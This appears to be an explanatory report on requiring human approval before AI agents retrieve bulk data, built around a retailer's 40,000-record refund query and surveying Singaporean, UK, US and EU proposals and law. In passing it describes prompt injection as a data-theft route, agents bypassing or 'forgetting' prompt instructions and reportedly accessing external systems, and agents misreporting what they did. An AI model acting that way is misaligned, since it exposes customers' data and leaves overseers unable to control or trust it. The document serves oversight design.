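# Human approval requirements for bulk data retrieval by AI agents

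## What is an approval requirement for bulk retrieval, and what is it meant to prevent?

An approval requirement for bulk retrieval is a rule that an AI agent may not read or copy large numbers of records until a person agrees. An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal using software tools. Retrieval means any reading or copying of stored data, such as rows in a customer database, messages in a mailbox or files on a shared drive. It is bulk retrieval when the agent collects many records, whether in one request or over thousands of small ones. Software enforces the rule at an approval gate, where it holds the agent's action until a person allows or refuses it. Regulators and standards bodies have proposed gates for agents' riskier actions, and some of their proposals would cover large or unusual reads of data.

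### Agents, tool calls and credentials

Definitions of an agent vary. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of how people use its Claude models, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), puts more emphasis on autonomy, meaning decisions and actions "with limited human supervision". Tools matter most for bulk retrieval, because a language model on its own produces only text and cannot open a database.

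The software around the model, known as the harness, connects it to the database. Many harnesses use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to outside programs. A server in front of the database publishes a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a schema of the inputs it accepts. The model selects a tool and writes the inputs, and the harness sends this request, known as a tool call, to the server. The server runs the query and returns the result, which the harness adds to the text from which the model produces its next step. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) ran their test agents in a loop like this until the task was complete or the agent hit a limit. They observe that each action leaves a distinct record. Because each action is a separate call, the harness can also hold a single call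 for approval before the server receives it.

The database also checks credentials, which an agent usually gets from a person or an organisation. The crudest method is for the user to hand over a password or run the agent inside their own account on their own computer. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on agent identity, says both practices are common and warns that they let the agent impersonate the user. A cleaner method is delegation through the OAuth standard, in which the user signs in to the service and approves specific kinds of access on a consent screen, and the service then issues the agent a token granting that access. South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues (2025) call this consent flow the main way agents reach email, social media and financial data. A company can also give an agent its own account.

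Each of these routes tends to create a standing permission that covers later requests after someone grants it once. Permission to read mail normally covers the whole mailbox as well as a single message. Stanford's *Responsible Agentic AI*, a guide for the university's staff and students, warns that agents often inherit their user's permissions, so a folder the user can open may also be open to the agent.

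An agent can have valid credentials for a store of data even when its task doesn't call for that data. *Beyond Zero* (2026), a paper on company security, gives a worked example. An internal agent, SalesGenie, and the employee who prompts it both have permission to read sales reports, so both pass the identity check. But the employee works only on financial-services accounts in one region, and the data in question are company-level figures that normally only the strategy and finance teams open. The system in the paper compares the data with the employee's work assignment, finds no match, and interrupts the request with two further challenges.

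Most cases are less suspicious than that. Suppose a manager at a retailer asks the company's customer-service agent why refunds have risen. The agent has standing permission to read the customer database because it looks up orders all day. It prepares a query that would return 40,000 customer records, which it would save to a file for analysis. The records include names, addresses, order histories, refund dates and support staff's notes from calls. Nobody has attacked the system, the credentials are valid, and the manager's question is sensible.

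### Approving, watching and checking afterwards

A company can involve a person before, during or after that query. It can require approval, so that the harness shows the manager the request and sends nothing to the database until she says yes. This is a human in the loop in the strict sense. It can instead let her monitor the agent, which works without asking while she watches its steps on a screen and can stop it. Or it can have someone check the log the next morning for calls that should not have happened.

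The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* sorts agents into five levels by the user's role, and treats the level as a design decision developers can make for any given set of capabilities. The same customer-service agent could run under any of the three arrangements.

For much agent work, monitoring is probably better than requiring approval. Anthropic found that experienced users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve fewer actions one by one and interrupt more often, and it concludes that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters. That suits programming, where a person can usually restore an earlier version of a file, but it suits data retrieval less well. A database can return 40,000 records before a manager finishes reading the notice that the query has started, and if she then stops the agent, the file of retrieved records still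 exists.

A log can instead help the company work out whose records the agent read and whom to notify. But Enterprise Security Tech, a trade publication, points out in its coverage of security guidance for agents that a compromised agent with excessive permissions can take sensitive data out while the audit log looks legitimate. If the agent ran on the manager's own login, the log may also not distinguish its reads from hers.

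### Why reading can do harm

Reading data can harm the people whom the records describe, or the company whose secrets they contain, even if the database is undamaged. Software designers nevertheless often treat reading as the safe part of what an agent does. Under the Model Context Protocol, a tool can carry a label stating that it only reads, and a blog post from the Model Context Protocol (2026) project suggests that software might skip the confirmation dialog for tools with that label. This makes sense if the only concern is damage to the database. When Anthropic had Claude rate the risk of actions in nearly a million tool calls on a scale from 1 to 10, retrieving and displaying patients' medical records averaged 4.4, above deploying patches to live web applications at 3.6. A model's ratings of its own traffic are rough evidence, but the order is plausible.

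A company can restore a deleted table from a backup, but it cannot undo a disclosure, because it cannot make people forget what they have seen and can rarely prove that every copy has been deleted.

Records that are harmless individually can also reveal a secret when combined. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Managing Data Governance Risks Of Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of old prices, procurement records and internal emails, which together may let an agent infer a negotiating strategy or a planned acquisition. In the refund case, one note about a cracked battery is trivial, but the same note in 900 records, combined with purchase dates, shows a product defect that the retailer may not have announced. Access rules don't handle this well because they apply to individual documents or tables. Booth and colleagues list as an open question how to determine the sensitivity of data that an agent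 has aggregated, and whether a user with access to the parts has a right to see the whole. An approval requirement based on volume would catch the 40,000 customer records, but an agent that reads thirty well-chosen documents from six departments could expose more without coming near the limit.

Retrieved records may also have left the organisation by the time they enter the model's working text, because the model often runs on another company's servers while the harness runs on the user's machine. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026) describes this as the common arrangement. Stanford's guide lists other routes, including tool calls to outside vendors, automatically written emails, and logs or memory that third parties keep. The company may not have the right to send some of the data. Mayer Brown points out that a contract allowing employees to use a client's information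 does not necessarily allow an AI agent to process it.

An attacker can exploit the same routes. Language models cannot reliably tell their user's instructions from instructions planted in a web page or an email. Security researchers call planting such text prompt injection. The programmer Simon Willison, whom the Model Context Protocol post cites, names three capabilities that together make data theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. A customer-service agent may well have all three, since it reads the database and customers' messages and sends replies. According to an article on Mondaq (2026), a legal commentary site, data can leave this way through a trusted agent without anyone breaching the company's perimeter.

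Agents can also mishandle data when no one is attacking them. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) describes agents with unrestrained access to data and tools that the task does not need. In one example, a travel-booking tool asks for "relevant" user data, and the model has to guess what that includes. Baek and colleagues, at the Korean and Singaporean AI safety institutes, tested three agents on 12 routine office and service tasks with no attacker present. One task was a refund request that required the agent to consult customer records and billing data. The two institutes built separate test environments and ran each agent ten times per task in each. Agents did everything correctly and handled all data safely in 15 to 58 per cent of runs, depending on the agent, the set of tasks and the environment. The failures included excessive database queries. The results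 show that careless handling is common, but they do not measure how often agents read too many records, because the tasks mostly tested what agents disclosed in emails, posts and reports.

These harms are not new, but AI agents have reduced the work that a large read takes. An employee who opened 40,000 customer records by hand, at one minute each, would need about 667 hours, or roughly four months of full-time work. She would get bored, or a colleague would notice. Mayer Brown argues that many companies have had weak control over their data for years, and that the consequences were contained because people could only handle so much data. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), a paper on the governance of machine identities, makes a similar comparison for theft, saying that agents can query and transmit data faster and on a larger scale than human insiders can.

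People have long been able to export a whole database with one command, but doing so took technical skill and access that most customer-service staff did not have, and somebody had to choose the dataset for a purpose. With an agent, a manager can trigger the same export by asking an ordinary question, possibly without knowing it. An approval requirement means that a person must again decide whether to export the data, which adds some delay.

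### What a reviewer would need to know

Suppose the gate works and the refund query appears on the manager's screen. The Model Context Protocol recommends showing the user a tool call's inputs before it is sent, partly to prevent accidental leaks. The inputs alone would help her little, because a database query might list a table, some column names and a date range without showing that 40,000 records match.

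The person approving a bulk retrieval would need to know its purpose and how these particular records bear on it. She would need a list of the fields, because refund dates and product codes could serve that purpose while home addresses could not. She would need the number of people as well as the number of records, since one customer may have several records and a single record may name someone else, such as the recipient of a gift. She would also need to know where the data will go, because a temporary file that the company deletes within the hour poses different risks from a shared folder, an outside model provider or the agent's long-term memory.

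An approver benefits most from knowing whether a smaller query would do, and in this case it would. The database can count refunds by month, product and reason and return a few dozen lines with no names. If one product stood out, the agent could then read the notes on a couple of hundred of its refunds. Stanford's guide similarly recommends that agents in general start with small batches before scaling up. If a manager refused the first query and suggested the counts instead, she would still get her answer, probably sooner.

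She might not think of that alternative, because she knows why she asked but perhaps not how the database works. She also has an interest in saying yes. A data-protection officer would know more about the records but less about the task. Baek and colleagues found mismatches between what agents claimed and what they did. That is a reason to give the reviewer the count, fields and destination from the database and the harness, and to treat the agent's own summary as a claim to check.

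Good information also does not help a reviewer who does not look at it. Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that follows repeated requests for approval. NIST likens it to attackers flooding a user with login prompts until the user accepts one. Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes, even against contrary evidence. A rubber stamp is an approval given without any check that could have led the reviewer to refuse. The manager would be rubber-stamping if she clicked "allow" on the 40,000 records because the agent's eleven earlier requests that morning had all been fine.

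## What do the proposals for AI agents ask for?

Someone has to decide that the refund query needs the manager's approval. In 2026, several public bodies published advice or draft law relevant to that decision. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) issued a governance framework for agents in January and revised it in May. A US senator released a draft bill in June, the UK's data protection regulator set out its expectations in October, and an international assembly of privacy regulators adopted a resolution in November. None of these texts is binding. All are meant to keep people in control of agents, but they differ on whether people should approve individual actions. The Singapore framework is the most specific about when an agent should stop.

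### Singapore's four checkpoints

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is guidance for organisations that build or buy agents. It collects emerging practices, mostly phrased as things a company should consider, and ignoring it is not in itself illegal. IMDA says that continuous oversight of every workflow is impractical at scale, and that people who have to keep it up become tired and too trusting. It therefore asks companies to choose the points at which an agent needs a person's approval to continue. Agents should stop for approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions, when their behaviour is atypical, and wherever their user has asked them to.

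The examples of high-stakes actions are editing sensitive data, making final decisions in fields such as healthcare and law, and doing anything that may trigger liability. The refund query doesn't edit data or make a decision about any customer. It might trigger liability, because a retailer that copies 40,000 customers' addresses to answer a question about refunds may be using more data than the law allows. But a person has to make that legal judgement beforehand, because software can't detect a liability the way it can detect a payment. A company that wanted this checkpoint to cover large reads would have to add them to its own list of high-stakes actions.

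IMDA's examples of irreversible actions are permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments. Disclosure isn't on the list, though it is at least as hard to reverse as a payment. When IMDA discusses reversibility as a risk factor, it asks whether a company could easily undo the changes an agent makes. Reading data changes nothing, so by that definition there is nothing to undo. The refund agent would need approval if it later tried to email its file to a supplier, but it would already have the 40,000 records by then.

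The checkpoint for atypical behaviour is more promising. One example is an agent that accesses a system or database outside its work scope. That test would probably stop the sales agent in *Beyond Zero*, which sought company-level figures for an employee who didn't need them. It would not stop the customer-service agent, whose job is to search the customer database. But IMDA also gives the example of an agent that selects a delivery route twice as long as the median, and a company could similarly require approval when an agent retrieves some multiple of the usual number of records. If a normal lookup returns one customer's record, the refund query returns 40,000 times as many, so any sensible limit would stop it.

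IMDA doesn't make that comparison itself, and the comparison has weaknesses. The company would need a baseline for each agent. An agent that compiles a sales analysis from the whole customer table every Monday would have such a high median that the software wouldn't flag a theft of the table. If an agent reads records one at a time, every request would match its median, so the software would also have to compare running totals.

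User-defined checkpoints exist because people accept different levels of risk. IMDA suggests letting users add their own limits to the organisation's, such as requiring approval for purchases above a certain amount. The manager could tell her agent to check with her before it reads more than 500 records. That is reasonable for her own mailbox. For a customer database, it gives the choice to the wrong person, because the pause inconveniences her but much of the harm from going without it would fall on customers.

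So the refund query would stop only if the retailer read the "atypical" checkpoint generously or wrote a rule of its own.

### How the framework treats reading

Other parts of the framework also focus on changes to data, which protects the database more than the people whose details are in it. IMDA describes four degrees of human involvement, adapted from the Knight Institute's levels of autonomy. In the middle two, an agent works by itself until it reaches a step that needs approval. The examples of such steps are writing to a database, deleting one and making a payment. In its list of risk factors, IMDA notes that an agent that can only read from a database cannot affect it. Its sample controls for data tools include withholding write access to sensitive databases unless the task strictly requires it.

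IMDA does treat access to sensitive data as a separate factor in its risk assessment, giving the example of an agent that might leak customers' personal data. The risk is higher if the agent has a persistent memory and can carry such data from one session to the next. IMDA also lists data breaches among the possible harms, including those that involve no attacker and happen because the agent fails to recognise that something is sensitive. A retailer that followed the framework would therefore rate its customer-service agent as risky when deciding whether to deploy it. But it could still let the agent make its largest reads without a checkpoint, because the framework uses one list for assessing risk and another for deciding what needs approval.

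IMDA does present approval for reading as a design option. In its diagram of possible programming agents, the most restricted agent can see the names of files in a directory but needs approval to open any of them. The agent next to it can search and read every file but cannot write. Requiring approval for every file would produce a great many requests.

IMDA suggests that the form of approval depend on the action. For "straightforward actions such as accessing a database", the person would simply approve or reject. For more complex matters, such as an agent's plan, it may be more productive to let the person edit the plan first. For high-risk actions, a company can require a written justification before the person approves or rejects.

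If the manager could only approve or block the refund query, she would have to start again to ask for monthly counts instead. If she could edit the request, she could remove the names and addresses and ask the database to do the counting. A written justification would also be useful, mainly to a data-protection officer who wanted to know six months later why the company had copied the records. Because refusals require a justification as well as approvals, the manager couldn't choose one answer just to avoid writing it.

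IMDA also wants approval requests to be short and clear, without long logs or raw data, and to include extra information such as a risk rating or a confidence score. The facts a reviewer needs about a bulk read would fit in three lines, covering the number of people, the fields and the destination. The confidence score would help less, because an agent can be entirely confident of finding 40,000 records whether or not it should retrieve them.

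### Limits around the checkpoint

An approval checkpoint works only if the agent cannot get around it. In May 2026, IMDA released a case study on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people use through chat apps such as Telegram and Slack. It advises companies to enforce approval through system-level controls where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" an instruction in its prompt. For bulk retrieval, having the server in front of the database refuse to return more than 1,000 records without approval is therefore a stronger control than telling the agent to ask first.

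IMDA recommends denying an action by default if the reviewer is unreachable or if the agent attempts something new for which the company has no approval policy. The provision for new actions could matter even more. If a retailer had set a policy for order lookups but had never considered exports, the agent's first export might be blocked automatically. That depends on how the software classifies actions. If the policy simply permits queries to the customer database, the software would treat an export as a permitted query with an unusually large result and allow it.

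Rate limits have a similar gap. IMDA suggests them to prevent excessive tool use while an agent is running. They would slow an agent that copied a database one record at a time, but not the refund query, which is a single call.

Permissions can limit some of what an agent retrieves before anyone has to approve a request. The framework advises giving an agent only the tools and data its task needs, for a limited time or a single session, with a defined way to request more. Users should not be able to grant an agent access that they lack themselves. A retailer that took this literally would let its customer-service agent look up only the order of the customer it was talking to. Someone would then have to consider granting new access before the agent could answer the manager's question about refunds. IMDA admits that current authorisation systems tend to have fixed scopes and handle changing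 needs poorly, so few companies may be able to do this well yet.

For more detailed controls, IMDA refers readers to a draft addendum on securing agentic AI from Singapore's Cyber Security Agency. IMDA takes from it a method called taint tracing, in which a company maps an agent's workflows to see how untrusted data can move through them. For the refund agent, this would show whether a customer's message, which anyone can write, could influence the database queries the agent composes. A company could then reserve its strictest approval gate for large reads that the agent makes after processing untrusted text.

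### Where Singapore's case studies put the person

The companies that contributed case studies to the framework mostly have people check results. Bank of Singapore uses agents to read clients' tax submissions, property documents and dividend statements and to draft a memo on where their wealth came from. Staff review the assessment of the documents and validate the final memo. X0PA, a recruitment software company, has people decide on the shortlist and the final selection. Tencent's coding assistant can read files without approval by default. Checking results is a sensible way to catch errors, and the bank's clients handed over their documents for this kind of assessment. But it can't prevent an agent from reading more than it should, because the check happens after the agent has read the data.

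Stability Solutions, which builds blockchain infrastructure, goes further and gives its internal agents access to as much information as possible so that they can coordinate work between teams. According to IMDA's case study, the company's first agent for outsiders instead gets a special dataset that the internal agents prepare, and employees vet incoming messages before it sees them to guard against prompt injection. The main limit on what this agent can disclose is the dataset, which other agents select.

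The payroll system of Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, comes closest to an approved bulk read. Its agent processes salaries once a month, working with many employees' records in one run. Before each cycle, the human resources director issues a digital credential that defines which employee records the agent may access, what expenses it may allow and the most it may transfer. Every action passes through protected hardware, which blocks anything outside those terms. The salary figures and bank details stay inside the hardware, and the agent receives only reference identifiers and the general reason for any flag.

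By Terminal 3's own account, a person approves a defined set of records in advance, once per cycle, and the agent does not need to interrupt her while it works. She can consider the scope when she has time. This suits payroll because the employer knows whose records the job requires. Advance approval is harder to apply to the refund question, since the manager did not know before she asked which records would matter. Terminal 3's other measure might transfer better. If the agent could have the database compute totals inside a protected environment and return only the results, the manager would get her answer without the agent holding any customer's name.

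### The UK's call for evidence

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) opened a call for evidence on agents on 8 October 2026, with a closing date of 20 November. It asked how organisations were managing the data protection risks and stated its current expectations on six themes where organisations had found the law unclear. According to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026), the ICO expects an agent's level of autonomy to be a "deliberate" design choice, and guardrails, permissions and approval thresholds to be proportionate to the risk of what the agent can do with personal data. It cites human approval for high-risk actions, least-privilege access and limits on tool use as emerging approaches.

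This wording fits large reads better than Singapore's examples do. It bases risk on what an agent can do with personal data, which includes exporting 40,000 names and addresses without changing any of them. But it doesn't define where "high-risk" begins. One retailer could set its threshold at 100 records and another at 100,000, and both could call their choice proportionate. A regulator could dispute the higher threshold after a breach, but the company would have had little guidance when choosing it.

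The ICO also suggests that a company register each agent to an owner, with a defined purpose, permissions and capabilities, which might do more to stop the refund query. Suppose the retailer has registered its agent to answer customers' questions about their orders. An analysis of refunds across the whole customer base is then outside the registered purpose, and the company has grounds to stop it however many records it involves. Legal 500 reports a related warning that if an agent finds a new use for people's data, that use is not automatically compatible with the company's reason for collecting the data. A check on purpose would also catch an agent that reads thirty well-chosen documents and stays below every volume limit.

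The regulator accepts that prompts, notifications and approval steps during a task may add "friction" for the user, but suggests that this may be necessary for transparency. An agent's sources and recipients can change each time it runs, so a general explanation at the start may not tell people enough about what happens to their data. An approval step partly solves this for someone whose agent is reading her own files, because she sees the request. In the refund case, the approval step doesn't inform the 40,000 customers, because the request goes to the manager.

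The manager's approval would not settle whether the query is lawful, either. According to Legal 500, the ICO's position is that a user's instruction does not give an agent a lawful basis for all the processing that may follow. The ICO adds that when automated decisions have significant effects on people, human input at one point in a chain of machine decisions will not necessarily count as meaningful involvement. A reviewer should have the authority to change the outcome and enough training to understand the system's logic and limitations. These standards may not strictly apply to the refund query, because it leads to no decision about any individual customer. They still describe a useful approver fairly well, and the manager more clearly has the authority than the training.

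The call for evidence has no legal force. The responses will shape future guidance and a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decision-making, which the ICO expects to have implications for agents. JD Supra's *The Future Of Agentic AI And Its Data Protection Implications* points out that the ICO's earlier report, from January 2026, is not formal guidance either. The ICO has also made enquiries with certain frontier AI laboratories and the UK's AI Security Institute after allegations that some agents had bypassed protections and accessed external systems. If those allegations are true, they are another reason to enforce approval outside the agent.

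### What privacy regulators have agreed

The Global Privacy Assembly, an international forum of data protection authorities, adopted a resolution on agentic AI at its meeting in Brussels from 16 to 18 November 2026. Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, sponsored it. LSDI's *IA agentica, la GPA richiama la supervisione umana*, an Italian article based on summaries by the French, Italian and Canadian authorities, reports that the resolution's two central points are that data protection duties apply to systems that can process personal data and make automated decisions, and that human oversight is important. The resolution states a common position among regulators and places no new duty on companies.

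The Global Privacy Assembly had already addressed oversight in its *Resolution on meaningful human oversight of decisions involving AI systems* (2025), which Canada's office submitted with co-sponsors that included the French, Belgian and Argentine authorities. As its title indicates, the resolution concerns decisions. Such oversight suits a bank that uses AI to refuse loans, because a person can review the application and reverse the refusal. It is less suited to retrieval, because when an agent copies a customer table, nobody has made a decision about the customers that a reviewer could reconsider, and the disclosure may already have harmed them. Future of Privacy Forum's *GPA 2025 AI development and human oversight of decisions involving AI systems* (2025) observes that all three of that year's resolutions framed AI policy in terms of risk. Regulators could extend a risk-based approach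 to large reads by treating volume as part of the risk.

Other bodies are at an earlier stage. Mondaq's *G7 Data Protection And Privacy Authorities Discuss Key Data Protection Issues* reports that the G7's privacy authorities discussed agents on 26 June 2026 and named a lack of human oversight among the risks. They agreed to share information but issued no joint statement on the subject. In the United States, NIST's text on agent identity is only a concept paper and leaves questions open. In May, China issued implementation opinions on the "standardized development of intelligent agents". *Global Digital Policy Roundup* (Buza and Giardini, 2026) lists them among that month's main developments in AI regulation.

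Direct supervision could have more effect on bulk retrieval than any of these. The Irish Data Protection Commission announced in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026), dated 4 December, that it had been engaging with several global technology companies about agents and the related training of models. It is the lead EU supervisor for those companies. If it persuaded one large provider to hold bulk reads for approval by default, the change could reach every European user of that provider's agent, including businesses unfamiliar with governance frameworks.

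### Permission in advance: the US draft

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, released his discussion draft of the AI AGENT Act on 29 June 2026. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, calls it the first draft federal law to deal with the power of agentic AI. Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, describes it as a consumer-protection measure that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would run and that is also meant to increase competition. Platforms with at least 50 million US customers or subscribers would have to maintain an interface for outside agents. A shopper could then send her own agent to Amazon. If she used Amazon's Alexa instead, Amazon would have to make sure that Alexa served her interests.

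The user would have to expressly authorise such an agent, in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner". Its provider would have to register it with the FTC. The agent would have to protect the user's data, including by limiting how it uses the data, and keep real-time records of its actions that the user can inspect. It could not act against the user's directions or reasonable expectations, or benefit itself at the user's expense. It could not pass its authority to another agent without the user's express and revocable permission. Of the duties Goodman lists, only the one on delegation requires further permission from the user, and none requires the agent to get approval for a particular action, such as making a purchase or reading a large amount of data.

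Suppose the shopper authorises an agent to manage her account with an online store, and it downloads ten years of her orders to recommend a cheaper coffee. Those duties would not require the agent to ask first. She could find the download in its records, withdraw her authorisation and argue that it did more than she could reasonably expect, but the agent would already have obtained her purchase history. A narrow authorisation would protect her better. If it covered only the last three months of groceries, the platform could refuse to send the rest. This protection depends on how precisely users can limit an authorisation, and they may not get that control, since permission to read email usually covers the whole mailbox.

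Goodman also doubts that even willing providers can fully control their agents, and she says that verifying an agent has stayed faithful to its user is a very hard technical problem. If she is right, a duty of fidelity will often take effect only after something has gone wrong. That is a reason to limit large reads in the platform's interface, where the limit would hold even if the agent misbehaved.

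But there is good reason to be cautious about including approval requirements in a competition measure. Goodman traces the draft to earlier rules on data portability and to Warner's 2019 proposal to make large social media platforms let users move their data to competing services. Moving an account's data requires bulk retrieval. A platform that could demand a fresh approval for every large read could make rival agents tiresome to use while its own assistant read the same data freely. The danger is smaller if the user, not the platform, sets the threshold and receives the request. That would be a reasonable arrangement for data about the user.

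The draft concerns agents that represent a user in dealings with a large platform. It would not apply to the refund query, because the retailer's agent works for the company on the company's own records.

### Does any proposal set a number of records?

Singapore's four checkpoints do not set a number of records at which an agent must stop for approval. Neither do the UK expectations that Legal 500 reports or the duties that Goodman lists from the Warner draft.

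IMDA uses quantities elsewhere. It mentions payments above a predefined amount, which the company or the user sets, and its delivery example uses a multiple of the median. Money is easier to limit this way because a thousand dollars is the same loss whichever invoice it pays, while records vary far more in sensitivity. A thousand refund dates with no names attached may be harmless, but a thousand call notes could include customers' illnesses and family troubles. A single official figure would be too strict for the dates or too lax for the notes.

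The lack of a figure is still a drawback, because it leaves the choice to companies that would like their agents to work without interruption. IMDA suggests that senior leaders, such as board members and department heads, define the limits on an agent's access to data, and that cybersecurity teams define the baseline guardrails. At the retailer, these people would have to set a threshold before any manager asked about refunds. They would need to know how many records the agent reads on an ordinary day, which many of them have probably never had reason to ask.

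## What does binding law already require?

The EU's AI Act, European data protection law and the US health privacy rules don't require a person to approve the refund query before it runs. The retailer could still break the law by running it, because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, limits how much personal data a company may use for a given purpose, no matter who approves the query. The closest thing to an approval requirement is a US rule that makes hospitals, pharmacies and health insurers review unusual disclosures of patients' records one at a time. US officials first published that rule in 2000, long before AI agents.

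### Oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14, the AI Act's main rule on human oversight, covers only high-risk AI systems. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under Article 26, the company that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it.

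The provider has to enable these overseers to understand what the system can and can't do, to notice when it misbehaves and to interpret its output. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

An overseer who can watch an agent and stop it seems to satisfy the wording of Article 14, so the article does not generally require approval in advance. This is a weakness for bulk retrieval, because stopping an agent does not recover the records it has already copied. But Article 14 also requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context, so a regulator could argue that a high-risk agent able to export thousands of files needs human approval before it does so. That argument is reasonable, but no court has ruled on it because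 Article 14 doesn't apply yet.

Article 14 also requires the provider to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, their possible tendency to rely too much on the system's output. This applies especially when the system gives them information or recommendations for their own decisions. A provider could arguably meet this duty with a page in the manual and a short training course. Article 14 doesn't require anyone to measure how often overseers reject what the system proposes.

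The EU AI Act requires confirmation for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in CCTV footage. The user of the system may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Both can come from the same organisation, and one can be the system's operator, according to a recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. EU or national law can waive the requirement as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. This exception probably covers many of the authorities that would want such a system.

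Even this rule, which requires two people to confirm a match, applies only after the retrieval. Under Annex III of the EU AI Act, biometric identification means establishing who someone is by comparing their biometric data with other biometric data, so the system may have compared one face with many thousands before it reports a match. Article 14 does not require anyone to approve that search. Lawmakers were worried about what happens to a person after an incorrect match, and confirmation helps with that.

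### Which agents are high-risk

The refund agent is very unlikely to be high-risk. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside safety assessment under certain EU laws. It is also high-risk if its purpose is among the uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that the classification depends largely on the provider's stated purpose for the system. Annex III doesn't include answering customers' questions about their orders or finding out why refunds have risen.

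The number of records does not affect the result of this test. Copying 40,000 customers' addresses would not normally make an agent high-risk, but ranking 30 job applicants would. The European Commission says on its help pages that a system that identifies people who need preventive care falls outside the Annex III entry on essential public services, provided that nobody uses its output to influence who gets the care. Such a system might have to read the medical records of a whole region to find those people.

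Retrieval systems may fall outside the high-risk class even in the areas that Annex III covers. A provider can exempt a system that performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. An agent that gathers applicants' documents into a folder for a recruiter might qualify. The exemption excludes systems that profile people, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS notes. Splitting the work between a gathering agent and a ranking agent would not avoid the high-risk class, because the European Commission would assess linked agents as one system if they served a high-risk purpose together. Adding a human approver would not avoid it either, because approval doesn't change a system's purpose.

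An ordinary office agent could still become high-risk through its marketing. Under the Commission's draft, a general-purpose agent counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertisements promote them. The law firm William Fry reads this as aimed at sellers of "enterprise copilot" products, a kind of agent a retailer might well buy.

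The retailer could also cause the change itself if it began using its agent to score support staff on their call notes, because evaluating workers is an Annex III use. This change of purpose could give the retailer the legal duties of a provider. The guidelines are not binding, however, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, reports that the Commission plans to adopt a final version of the guidelines by the end of 2026.

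### When the duties begin

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates are fixed regardless of when technical standards are ready, so companies shouldn't plan on another extension.

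High-risk systems already in use on the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A recruitment agent that a private company installs in November 2027 could therefore run for years without the oversight Article 14 requires. It is unclear whether replacing the agent's underlying model would count as a significant change. Providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

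For the refund query, the Act's main requirement for the retailer is modest. Like any company that uses an AI system, the retailer must take measures to support its staff's "AI literacy", but it need not guarantee a particular level. The retailer could use staff training to teach managers that one question can make an agent copy 40,000 records. The GDPR's requirements already apply, and the Omnibus leaves them in place.

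### Decisions about people

Article 22 is the part of the GDPR that most resembles a human-in-the-loop rule. With some exceptions, it gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. If a bank's software rejects a loan application, for example, the applicant can ask for a person to review the case, and the reviewer can grant the loan.

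The refund query leads to no such decision, so Article 22 doesn't apply. It could apply if the agent then used the retrieved records to identify 300 customers who return a lot of goods and blocked their future refunds. This might well be a significant decision, and the retrieval would have been its first step. According to Legal 500, the ICO expects companies to assess an agent's whole workflow for this reason. The manager's approval of the original query would not count as human involvement in the decision to block refunds, because she would have agreed only to an analysis, without considering whether any of the 300 customers deserved to lose their refunds.

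The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR. Under the new Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". A person must therefore take part in the decision itself, and approving a database query beforehand is unlikely to count. The law firm DAC Beachcroft adds that a company judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision relied on automated profiling. Ministers can also make regulations specifying what counts as meaningful involvement in particular cases.

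The UK test is stricter about what counts as human involvement, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* as a whole gives companies more freedom to make decisions without it. The law firm Freshfields explains that the general ban on significant automated decisions now applies only to decisions that involve special categories of data, such as health or religious belief. For other data, a company may let software decide if it provides safeguards. It must tell people about the decision and let them contest it and obtain human intervention. Most of the Act's key data protection provisions were in force by February 2026.

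A UK retailer might therefore be able to let its agent block the 300 customers, as long as the retailer offered those safeguards and had a lawful basis for using the data. If the agent relied on call notes that mentioned illness, the stricter rule would apply. Neither rule requires anyone to approve the query that found the customers.

### What the GDPR requires of a large read

Other parts of the GDPR apply directly to retrieval, because reading and copying personal data both count as processing. Under Article 5's principle of data minimisation, a company may process only the personal data it needs for its purpose. Simple counts would probably answer the manager's question, so her query is likely to breach the GDPR even if she and the company's data-protection officer have approved it.

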